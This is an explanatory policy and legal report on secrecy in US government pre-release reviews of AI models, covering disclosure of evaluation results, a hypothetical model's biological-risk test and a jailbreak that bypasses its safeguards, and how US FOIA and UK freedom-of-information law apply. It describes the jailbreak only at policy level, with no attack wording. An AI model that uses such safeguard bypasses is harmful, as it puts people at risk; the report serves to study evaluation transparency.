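Companies can advertise a review even when its results are secret. De Mooy pointed out in August that a company could announce that its model had successfully completed the 30-day review. Such a statement, like Sam Altman's remark that Astra's review was "productive", gives the public some of the reassurance of a pass without disclosing what the testers failed to check. The danger of false reassurance is a good reason not to publish a bare "pass", but also a good reason to publish the results with their limitations. American car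 regulators similarly publish crash-test data, as ABC News notes, although those tests can't guarantee a driver's safety either.

### The process is too immature to be worth showing

In August 2026 a Semafor columnist compared today's AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of science and regulation to make safe. He argued that people shouldn't fear that the government was hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector. The framework's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming, especially in offensive cyber, and the government would want to keep that information private anyway. So the public loses little by not seeing the framework.

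This is a better reason not to panic than to keep the framework secret. The columnist himself observes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. Also, if the framework contains very little, publishing it would do officials little harm, beyond perhaps some embarrassment.

An immature process has more to gain from criticism than a mature one. In early 2026 CAISI published a draft guide to automated testing and invited comments until 31 March, although it acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings from their own work on the reliability of AI agents. Immaturity is a good reason to label results as preliminary, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3, but it doesn't justify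 withholding any of the five things.

### The case against secret criteria

The rules of a review are the hardest part to justify keeping secret, and critics have concentrated on them. On 9 September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 26 other groups wrote to President Trump. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the groups accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts of the White House AI framework, but say it has a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

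If the criteria overlook a danger, outsiders can't point it out. The companies under review might notice, but they have little reason to ask for a harder test. Independent researchers also can't check whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound, according to the opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) calls for a network of independent laboratories that would publish their processes and results, and compares this with the independent verification society expects for medicines.

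It is also hard for officials to apply secret rules evenly, or at least to prove that they have. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed by officials said the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials could therefore treat two similar models differently, and neither developer could easily show it. The Homeland Security Newswire piece warns that people will suspect favouritism whether the government approves a model or restricts it. Those suspicions may be wrong, but officials can't easily refute them without disclosing the rules.

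The coalition also argues that the secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories, because only the largest companies have seen the framework. This argument seems right for small companies with closed models, but it is less convincing for open-source developers, since Axios reports that the framework excludes open models.

The best objection to publishing criteria is that developers could game them. If the government reviews every model above a certain amount of training computation, a company can stay just below the limit and then improve the model with methods that use less computation. De Mooy accepts this and would therefore use a public threshold only to tell developers whether they face a review. The government could keep its detailed tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption strength and computer performance but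 classified methods of assessment.

Some senators have asked for a similar split. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), sent in August, asks the administration for an unclassified explanation of its standards for restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary.

### A biological evaluation, line by line

Suppose CAISI tests Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, to see whether it could help a novice with laboratory work on viruses. The testers write 120 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. With its safeguards off, Heron scores 58%, compared with 30% for biology undergraduates and 50% for specialists. A tester also finds a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards. The numbers are invented.

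The table below applies two sets of published guidance to CAISI's report. The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts information into public, trusted-network and private tiers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. "Vetted readers" are people such as approved researchers, officials and other developers' safety staff, and "at launch" means the day Heron goes on sale.

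| Line in the report | Who could read it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI tested Heron; dates and versions | Everyone, at launch | Earlier disclosure could reveal an unannounced product |
| The question: can Heron help a novice with virus work? | Everyone, at launch | Too general to help an attacker |
| The full attack scenario | Vetted readers | Could serve as a plan |
| What scores would count as worrying or reassuring | Everyone, at launch | Readers need this to interpret the result |
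| Number of questions, their format and the marking method | Everyone, at launch | Gives away no answers |
| One sample question, without the virus's name | Everyone, at launch | Shows how hard the test is |
| The other 119 questions, and the answers | Testers only, while the test is in use | Contamination, and some dangerous content |
| Heron's overall score, margin of error and human scores | Everyone, at launch | Main finding, with no instructions in it |
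| Scores for each laboratory technique | Vetted readers | Shows where Heron would help an attacker most |
| Effort spent on getting the best performance from Heron | Everyone, at launch | Shows how hard the testers tried |
| The exact prompts and extra training they used | Vetted readers | Others could copy them |
| The fact that a jailbreak beat the safeguards | Everyone, after a fix or on a set date | Early notice could attract attackers |
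| The wording of the jailbreak | The laboratory and relevant officials; others after a fix or a set delay | Gives attackers a working method |
| Test transcripts | A harmless sample for everyone, at launch; the rest for vetted readers | Lets outsiders look for errors |
| Emails about how to interpret the score | Officials only, with a public summary of serious disagreements | Protects frank advice |
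| Limitations, conclusions and the release decision | Everyone, at launch | Readers need them to judge the review |

Most of these choices are easy, and more than half the lines can be at least partly public on launch day. The score is one of the harder cases. The Frontier Model Forum would generally publish high-level findings, but it says researchers may publish only something like an overall risk level when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Heron's 58% doesn't show an attacker how to get past the safeguards, so CAISI could reasonably publish it while delaying news of the jailbreak.

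The score would mean little without the thresholds. STREAM asks evaluators to say which results would strongly suggest that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those thresholds before the test. CAISI might have decided in advance that a score below the undergraduates' 30% would be good evidence that Heron couldn't give much help. A score of 58% would then leave open the possibility that it could, but wouldn't prove that Heron could guide a novice through real laboratory work, which is harder than answering questions about it.

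Experts disagree about whether to publish the methods that testers use to get the best performance from a model. The Forum would share the details only with trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts want them public. STREAM calls for enough detail to understand what the testers did. The Forum also suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to publish the number of hours testers spent and the general techniques they used.

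The jailbreak should become public eventually. The Forum suggests wider sharing after a fix or after a preset period, such as 12 months. A fix is realistic if Heron runs on the laboratory's own computers. If Heron were an open-weight model, the laboratory couldn't repair the copies that people had already downloaded, so a complete fix might never come. CAISI would have to choose a date and weigh the remaining danger at that point.

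For transcripts, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses redacting sensitive details that aren't central to the results and restricting access to high-risk reports. When CAISI does withhold something, STREAM offers a partial substitute for publication, in which an independent body reads the withheld material and the public report includes a statement from that body. UK AISI could do this for Heron if CAISI and the laboratory let it see the questions and the detailed results.

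CAISI would also have to stop temporary secrecy from becoming permanent by default. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a written justification for every restriction. The justification would explain who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access could reduce that harm, what level of disclosure applies, and when the committee will reconsider the restriction. If any of this is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction.

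The committee would also publish a short log entry. For Heron's test questions, the committee might state that CAISI was withholding 119 items, that only testers could read them, and that it would reconsider when CAISI retired the test. The entry would also list the members who signed. People could then challenge the restriction as too broad, question the committee's independence, or object if CAISI kept the questions secret after the review date.

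## What can a US freedom-of-information request obtain?

Outsiders can file a FOIA request, and if the agency refuses it, they can ask a judge to make the agency defend the refusal. In 2026, Protect Democracy used FOIA to seek records about the White House framework. It received 132 heavily redacted pages, and then a letter withholding another 60 pages in full. The letter came with an index of the withheld records, which gives more official detail about the framework than anything the White House has chosen to release.

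### Which bodies and records FOIA covers

FOIA applies to federal agencies, including the Commerce Department, the Treasury, NIST and the NSA. It doesn't apply to Congress, the courts or private companies. Courts treat a White House office as an agency if it has substantial authority of its own, but not if it only advises and assists the president. On that basis, a federal appeals court held in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996) that the National Security Council isn't subject to FOIA.

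The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates national cyber policy from inside the White House, seems to be subject to FOIA. Protect Democracy points out that Congress created it by statute, and ONCD proposed FOIA regulations in March (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) also has FOIA regulations.

Whether an office only advises the president matters more as AI testing moves towards the White House. The Associated Press reported in November that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force". FOIA would cover the force's files only if it does more than advise the president. FOIA still covers the records that CAISI's staff keep at the Commerce Department, but not a discussion that takes place entirely inside an advisory White House office.

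The Presidential Records Act covers those papers instead. People can normally start requesting them five years after the president leaves office, which for Trump's current term means January 2034. Even then, requests wait in a queue. In a notice about records from Trump's first term, the National Archives (2026) proposed to open 4,402 pages in whole and 893 in part. It had to give the former and current presidents 60 working days to object, and either could ask for another 30.

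FOIA also covers only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court defined these as records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), private researchers had used federal grants to run a study that raised doubts about the safety of some diabetes drugs. Doctors who distrusted the findings used FOIA to request the raw data. The Court held that the data weren't agency records because the government had never obtained them, although the terms of the grant gave it the right to do so.

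The same reasoning would apply to Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections. Suppose CAISI's agreement lets it ask for the laboratory's test logs. A requester can't get them through FOIA until CAISI obtains them. If CAISI's testers only read the logs on the laboratory's own computers, the requester would probably still lose. A government that wanted to avoid disclosure could therefore do much of its reviewing without keeping copies.

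### From request to lawsuit

A requester has to describe the records well enough for an official to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide what to release and what to withhold, and it can take ten more in unusual circumstances. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington held that to meet this deadline an agency must at least gather and review the records, decide which exemptions to claim and tell the requester. Acknowledging the request isn't enough, but the agency can release the records later.

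Agencies often miss the deadline, and the requester can then sue without appealing first, but courts can give the agency more time. FOIA Advisor (2026), a site that tracks FOIA rulings, describes a February decision that gave the Food and Drug Administration part of the delay it wanted. The court did so because another court had ordered the agency to release up to 180,000 pages a month.

Requesters can also ask for expedited processing, which puts their request ahead of others. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it. Unless someone's life or safety is at risk, the requester must be mainly in the business of informing the public and must show an urgent need to inform it about government activity. Judges have twice found that Protect Democracy "easily" meets the first of these two conditions.

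On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent almost identical requests to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names of companies that had joined or might join, and the legal authority behind it. For GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, it asked for the terms of participation and the same details about companies and legal authority.

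ONCD replied to Protect Democracy's request on 17 August, giving it the number 26-F-142 and saying a response would take more than 20 days because of "limited resources to search, locate, and review the records you seek" (quoted in court filings, Protect Democracy 2026). The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't answer within ten days. OSTP told Protect Democracy to deliver its request by another route, and the group did so on 25 August.

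ONCD had been slow with other requesters too. In December 2025, America First Legal (2026), a conservative legal group, asked it for records on the Biden administration's misinformation policies. According to the group's complaint, ONCD took no more than six days to refuse to expedite the request, but had sent nothing further when the group sued. That request was number 26-F-103. If ONCD numbers its requests in order, it received only about 40 in the next eight months. That doesn't look like an overwhelming caseload, though ONCD may have very few people to handle it.

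When an agency refuses a request on time, the requester normally has to appeal within the agency before suing. The agency must allow at least 90 days to file an appeal, and it then has another 20 working days to decide it. But at least one judge has held that a requester can sue over a refusal to expedite without appealing first. Protect Democracy appealed ONCD's reply anyway and sued all four agencies on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline expired for ONCD, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

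It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have made the agencies finish searching by 15 September and, by 30 September, produce the records or justify withholding them. Protect Democracy admits in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases. Judges grant them mainly when the records would lose their value before the case ends. In 2026, one judge granted such an order for records about the Justice Department's efforts to collect voter information during an election cycle. But in April another judge refused to order early release of the training documents given to Justice Department staff who redacted the Epstein files, according to FOIA Advisor.

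When a refusal is challenged in court, judges review it afresh and the agency has to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a FOIA case against the Justice Department. Judges can't easily review a refusal if only the agency knows what the records are, so agencies normally file a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the exemption claimed for it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a law professor sought the government's evaluations of how its agencies managed their staff. The government had claimed only in general terms that the evaluations were exempt, and the appeals court told it to be specific.

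Requesters often ask for an index in their first letter, as Protect Democracy did, but agencies rarely have to provide one until somebody sues. Even then, the index can be poor. In a February 2026 court filing published by Judicial Watch (2026), the plaintiffs in a 2023 case against the FBI were still complaining that the index lacked the required justifications. Their next step would be to seek summary judgment, a ruling on the written evidence without a trial. Most FOIA lawsuits that reach a ruling end this way.

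### What came back

OSTP was the first agency known to have produced records. By 15 September, three weeks after OSTP received the redelivered request, Protect Democracy had 132 pages and shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely greyed out. He learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the conversation.

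Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint status report filed on the same day. It now asked for the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners under the framework, and the legal authority for both programmes. Narrower requests usually get quicker answers, but this one no longer asked which companies had joined or been invited to join, which many people wanted to know.

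ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. The fullest account of its letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known news site, but it worked from the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted, and The Information separately reported the refusal. ONCD said that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, that all of them were exempt in full, and that it couldn't reasonably separate out anything for release. The index describes them as follows:

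| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 records, all emails except for one Commerce Department letter, telling AI laboratories which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

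Before this, the public had only an unnamed official's word that the framework was finished, and press reports based on people officials had briefed. Now the public also has the document's title, date and length. The date is one day before the deadline in Executive Order 14409, which supports the official's claim that the administration finished on time. The length is perhaps more interesting, because it would be hard to fit detailed standards for judging a model into seven pages along with the rules on access, timing and partners. Either the standards are in another document, or officials are working without detailed ones. This fits with Axios's report that the framework doesn't clearly define some of its main terms.

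The 28 partner records start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had final written rules. At that time, Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations, and CNBC reported on 26 June that OpenAI was limiting its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. The dates make Protect Democracy's allegation of a private agreement with OpenAI more plausible, but they don't confirm it, because neither the letter nor the index names the companies taking part. The number of records also doesn't show how many partners there are.

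The government cited only one record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE: the draft executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. If the searches were adequate, none of the four agencies holds a separate document identifying that authority. The Justice Department may hold one, since its Office of Legal Counsel appears in the index, but Protect Democracy didn't sue that department.

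The index also has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the terms may be at the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, which helped launch the clearinghouse and aren't defendants either.

### Exemption 1 and the "unclassified" framework

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Under Executive Order 13526, which has set the rules for classification since 2009, an official with classification authority must decide that the information falls into one of several listed categories and that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Officials may not classify information to hide violations of the law or avoid embarrassment.

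US agencies may classify a document after someone has requested it, but the conditions are stricter. They must consider each document individually, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior official responsible for classification must take part personally or direct the work. The information must also not already be public through an authorised release.

In this case the government claims Exemption 1 for the framework, which is dated 31 July. An unnamed White House official had apparently called it unclassified on 3 August, and Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August. The executive order classifies only the benchmarking process.

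The official's anonymous remark in a news story is weak evidence of the framework's legal status. The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely about the whole programme. Officials may also have classified the framework after 3 August, which they were allowed to do if they met the conditions. If they did so after the request arrived, ONCD should be able to name the senior official involved.

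The document may also be only partly classified, for instance in a passage about the NSA's thresholds. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports a similar White House argument, that some national security tests could contain classified information. Exemption 1 would then protect only the classified part, and ONCD would need another reason to withhold the rest.

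Bot Mutiny quotes the letter's prediction of "grave damage to national security", which doesn't exactly match any of the three classification levels in Executive Order 13526. Those levels depend on whether disclosure could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". The mismatch may just be careless drafting, but a judge would want to know which level ONCD means.

A judge could also ask when officials classified the framework, whether they marked it, and who has read it. Some employees of the AI companies that reportedly saw it may hold security clearances. If officials also showed it to people without clearances, the government would find it harder to argue that they had treated it as classified. But judges usually defer to the government on how much harm a disclosure would do. Protect Democracy told the court that it isn't seeking classified information, so a valid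 classification would put the framework outside what the group says it wants. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of the government's claims.

### Exemption 3 and the cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects. The statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding or specify fairly precisely what the agency can withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also refer to Exemption 3 by number. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted, and many entries are narrow. The Civil Service Reform Act entry, for example, covers certain training and guidance materials on labour relations.

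ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which requires agencies to withhold the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government under the act. A threat indicator is information that describes or identifies an attack or a weakness, such as a software flaw. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

The flaw reports that companies send to GOLD EAGLE seem to fit these definitions well. Review rules written by officials, or an email naming an approved customer, seem much harder to fit. ONCD may have an argument that they do, but it will have to explain it record by record.

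The possible expiry of the act's protections on 30 September probably does not affect the case, because the act would still protect information that companies shared before then, and the latest record in the index is from 17 September.

### Exemption 4 and the laboratories' secrets

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from someone else. One of the main cases, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), concerned documents much like AI safety reviews. A public-interest group asked for safety reports that a nuclear industry body had written about events at power plants and given to the regulator voluntarily, on condition that it didn't release them. The appeals court in Washington held that information supplied voluntarily is confidential if the supplier wouldn't normally make it public. For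 information that companies had to supply, the government needed to show more, such as a likelihood of substantial competitive harm.

In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that harder test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received from the national food-stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary. It also criticised lower courts for reading the exemption more narrowly than its words require.

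Both decisions help AI laboratories, which submit models and documents voluntarily. The executive order also provides for confidentiality terms. If Heron's developer sent CAISI its internal risk report, CAISI could probably withhold most of it. CAISI would normally have to warn the company before releasing anything the company had marked as confidential, and the company could sue to stop the release. A company can also consent to disclosure, and a requester can ask it to do so.

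Exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from a company. CAISI's testers produce their own scores, which belong to the government. CAISI could withhold a score under this exemption only if releasing it would reveal something the company had supplied, such as how a safeguard works.

The same issue affects the 28 partner records. Government officials wrote them and sent them to the laboratories, but the government says that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which companies typically keep private. The decision to approve a particular customer is the government's own, but it is hard to release that decision without also naming the customer. The argument for secrecy would be weaker for any partner that has already announced its access. It also doesn't explain why ONCD withheld every line of all 46 pages, including any standard wording about what partners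 may do with a model.

### Exemption 5 and the finished rules

Exemption 5 covers internal government memos and letters that the government could keep from an opponent in an ordinary lawsuit. Bot Mutiny reports that ONCD claims three privileges under this exemption, covering deliberation, legal advice and the president's communications.

The deliberative privilege applies only to records that come before a decision and form part of the discussion leading to it. The government's strongest claim looks to be for the draft executive order, which seems to meet both conditions. The privilege for legal advice may also cover some of the draft, since it reportedly includes a discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel.

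The framework is different because the White House has said it is finished. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 doesn't protect the reasons and rules an agency has adopted. Judges often explain this as a ban on "secret law". Exemption 5 also covers only records internal to the government, and in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) the Court refused to treat papers as internal when the government had exchanged them with outsiders pursuing their own interests. AI companies have an obvious interest in the rules for reviewing their models, so the framework will be difficult to describe as internal if officials gave it to them.

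The presidential communications privilege is broader and can protect final documents. It covers communications that the president or his close advisers send or receive while making decisions. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a district judge in Washington ordered the release of a directive by President Obama on development aid. The directive was unclassified, and the government had distributed it well beyond the president's close advisers. Protect Democracy can argue that the framework is similar, but the government says the framework is classified, and one district judge's decision doesn't bind another.

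### Releasing the rest, and refusing to confirm or deny

If part of a record is exempt, the agency must still release any other part it can reasonably separate. In its request, Protect Democracy cited *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977), under which an agency should explain how much of a document is exempt and how the exempt material is spread through it.

Since 2016, FOIA has also required agencies to release exempt records unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law prohibits disclosure. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the appeals court in Washington rejected general statements that disclosure would make officials less frank, and required the agency to explain how releasing the particular record would cause that harm. The 2016 requirement has less effect on Exemption 3,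 because another law usually prohibits releasing those records.

These duties seem to be among the better grounds for challenging the October letter. Some of the framework presumably repeats the public executive order, such as its 30-day limit on early access, and it is hard to see what harm releasing that part could do.

Agencies can sometimes refuse even to confirm or deny that a record exists, which is known as a Glomar response. The agency must show that an exemption covers the mere existence of the record. In *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI’s Stonewalling over Payments* (2026), the New Civil Liberties Alliance describes such a dispute over its own request. It says the FBI wouldn't search for records of payments to social media companies, or say whether it had any, although the FBI had publicly acknowledged reimbursing some of them. The group made its request in January 2023 and in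 June 2026 was still asking a judge to rule.

ONCD didn't respond in this way, so the public learned a good deal from the index. The NSA might respond this way if, for example, someone asked whether it had designated a particular model as covered. A laboratory's announcement wouldn't necessarily help the requester, because courts generally require the government itself to have acknowledged the information. Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review therefore probably wouldn't be enough.

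### The border agency's model cards

A redacted release can be more useful than a complete refusal. US Customs and Border Protection gave FedScoop redacted model cards, which are short documents that describe an AI model's purpose, performance and limitations. ONCD, by contrast, decided that it could not release any part of its 60 pages.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the cards are an agency's documentation of particular AI models, while the framework contains rules for reviewing models that companies haven't yet released. But a model card's standard format, with separate headings, also helps requesters. An official can release the stated purpose and black out a sensitive test result without having to edit a long memo sentence by sentence. Standard forms and summaries are therefore good things to request.

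### Writing a useful request

A requester first needs to work out which agency holds the record. Protect Democracy sent its Commerce Department request to the Bureau of Industry and Security, not to NIST, and asked about rules and participants instead of test results, so its lawsuit wasn't designed to produce CAISI's findings on any model. A request for those findings should go to NIST. Other agencies that took part in a test may also hold copies and redact them differently, so it may be worth sending them the same request.

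FOIA requires agencies to provide records, not to answer questions. A request for "records sufficient to show the name of each model CAISI has tested" is therefore better than "Which models has CAISI tested?", because an official can satisfy it with a single spreadsheet. Including titles and dates also helps. The October index lets anyone request the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" of 31 July 2026 by name.

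The request should also list the places to search. In July 2026 Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, asked the Office of Management and Budget for records about federal use of the chatbot Grok. Its request listed email, calendars, Microsoft Teams, text messages, archived messaging platforms, shared drives and a chat system called Mattermost. A list like this helps when testers never wrote a formal report. Protect Democracy also asked for records of the search itself, including the search terms and whose files officials had checked. Those records make it easier to challenge an inadequate search.

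It is sensible to put easy and difficult items in separate requests, so that a dispute about classified material doesn't delay a simple list. Unpublished reviews of open-weight models are a particularly good target. The developers usually haven't given CAISI anything in confidence, so Exemption 4 will often have nothing to protect. A request to NIST might read:

> 1. Records sufficient to show the name of each model and the dates of testing for the more than 40 evaluations that NIST announced in May 2026.
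> 2. The final report on each of those evaluations that concerned an open-weight model, or the most recent draft if there is no final report.
> 3. Records sufficient to show the overall scores and the names of the tests for the same open-weight models.
>
> Please exclude test questions, answers and the wording of jailbreaks. Please release any part of a record that you can separate from exempt material.

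The last paragraph gives up material that NIST would certainly fight to withhold and that responsible requesters shouldn't publish anyway. FOIA protects test questions only weakly. Agencies used to withhold similar material under Exemption 2, but in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) the Supreme Court restricted that exemption to personnel matters. An agency that wants to prevent contamination must now find another ground for withholding, such as classification.

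The table shows how the law might apply to records about Heron. Except for the two records that FOIA plainly doesn't cover, these are estimates, and a judge could disagree with any of them.

| Record | Within FOIA? | Main obstacle | What a requester might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's risk report, if only the laboratory has it | No | Not an agency record, under *Forsham* | Nothing |
| CAISI's copy of the same report | Yes | Exemption 4 | Its title and date, and perhaps some headings |
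| CAISI's scores for Heron | Yes | Exemption 1 if classified; Exemption 4 if they reveal the laboratory's secrets | The overall scores, if neither applies |
| CAISI's draft report | Yes | Exemption 5 | Some factual passages |
| Emails between testers about the results | Yes | Exemption 5 | Names, dates and some facts |
| CAISI's message telling the laboratory what to fix | Yes | Exemption 4, or Exemption 1 if classified | Proof that CAISI asked for a change |
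| The NSA's decision on whether Heron is a covered model | Yes | Exemption 1, and a separate statute protecting NSA activities | Perhaps not even confirmation that it exists |
| National Security Council minutes about Heron | No | Not an agency | Nothing until at least five years after the president leaves office |

Requesters also need to keep track of a request after sending it. Some agencies have written to people with old requests, asking whether they are still interested, and closed the requests of those who didn't reply. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, reported in August that a federal court had struck down an Energy Department policy of this kind, which could have closed thousands of requests. The US Agency for International Development had a nearly identical policy, so it is still safer to answer such a letter on the day it arrives.

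## Do British and European access laws reveal more?

On paper, British and EU access laws should reveal more than the US FOIA. For most grounds of refusal, they make officials consider whether disclosure would be in the public interest, and FOIA has no general test of this kind. Britain also has a regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can read what a department has withheld and order its release at no cost to the requester. The British government has revealed much more than the American government about how American models behave, but its access law doesn't seem to be the reason, since UK AISI published most of this information voluntarily.

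### Who answers for UK AISI

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI because the institute is part of a government department, which answers requests on its behalf. That department has been the Cabinet Office since July 2026, when the institute moved there from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

A requester could easily ask the wrong department. On 30 November, the page on the institute's website with de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still had a footer placing the institute in DSIT. Some of DSIT's older papers on AI may also have gone to one of the other two departments. The Act requires officials to give requesters reasonable help, so if the Cabinet Office doesn't hold a record, it should direct them to the right department.

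The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office functions that serve him are joining his staff in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which will include an AI taskforce. A similar move in Washington could put records outside FOIA, but Britain's Act has no such gap because it covers the Cabinet Office, and the prime minister's office counts as part of that department.

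The British right also covers information, not just documents, so a department has to answer a question if its records contain the answer. The consultancy Valliance used this right to ask what had come of the government's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The department replied that it had run no trials under the memorandum in more than seven months, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026).

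### The requests people have made

There seems to be no published request for UK AISI's test results or for the agreements under which laboratories give it their models, and no published ICO decision on such a request. Such requests may well exist, since departments publish only some of their replies, but the closest published ones concern smaller matters.

In September 2024, someone asked DSIT about an invitation-only AI safety conference that the institute was holding in San Francisco. The requester wanted to know how the organisers had chosen the guests, what the event would cost the public, and which people or organisations they had invited. DSIT's *Response* (2024), sent within a week, described the intended audience but withheld the guests' names as personal data under section 40(2) of the Act. The requester pointed out the next day that the question had also covered organisations.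 Nine days later, in a second *Response* (2024), DSIT listed more than 40 of them, including Apollo Research, METR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both replies were quick by the standards of the American requests, though the information was hardly sensitive.

Requests for company agreements can be refused for exceeding the cost limit. In September 2025, someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which has never been the institute's parent, for every current and former agreement it held with 14 named organisations, two of them Anthropic companies. In *FOI2025/08916* (2025), DCMS refused the whole request because finding the documents would cost more than £600, and suggested asking about two or three organisations instead. DSIT has equated the same limit with 24 hours of work. Officials can count time spent finding and extracting the information, but not time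 spent deciding what to redact. A request for one named report should therefore fall within the limit, while a request for "everything about OpenAI" probably wouldn't.

The most encouraging case for requesters involves the tax authority, HMRC. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, asked whether a compliance team there was using large language models. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) describes how HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it, then told the ICO that it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding any. Elsbury took the case to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against ICO decisions. He won more than a year and a half after his request, and the tribunal told HMRC to say whether it held the information.

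### What the Cabinet Office could refuse

The Act contains about two dozen exemptions. For most of them, section 2 lets a department withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, the department has to release the information. A few exemptions are absolute, so this test doesn't apply to them. The exemptions below are the most likely to matter for UK AISI.

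| Section | What it protects | Public-interest test | A record it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Information the department already meant to publish | Yes | A finished report awaiting its launch date |
| 22A | Continuing research that is due to end in a published report, if disclosure would cause harm | Yes | Early results from an unfinished series of tests |
| 23 | Information from or about the security bodies | No | Comments on a model from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
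| 24 | National security | Yes | A method of getting attack tools out of a model |
| 27 | Relations with other states, and information they supplied in confidence | Yes | CAISI's comments on a joint test |
| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes | Advice to ministers on regulating laboratories |
| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | Not under section 2, but the law of confidence has a public-interest defence | A laboratory's description of its safeguards |
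| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | Results for a model nobody has announced |

Section 23 is the hardest exemption to get around. It covers any information that relates to a security body such as GCHQ, even if the information is harmless. UK AISI works on cyber defence with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. For the institute's cyber tests, a requester may do better to ask for the scores alone than for a report that includes the centre's comments.

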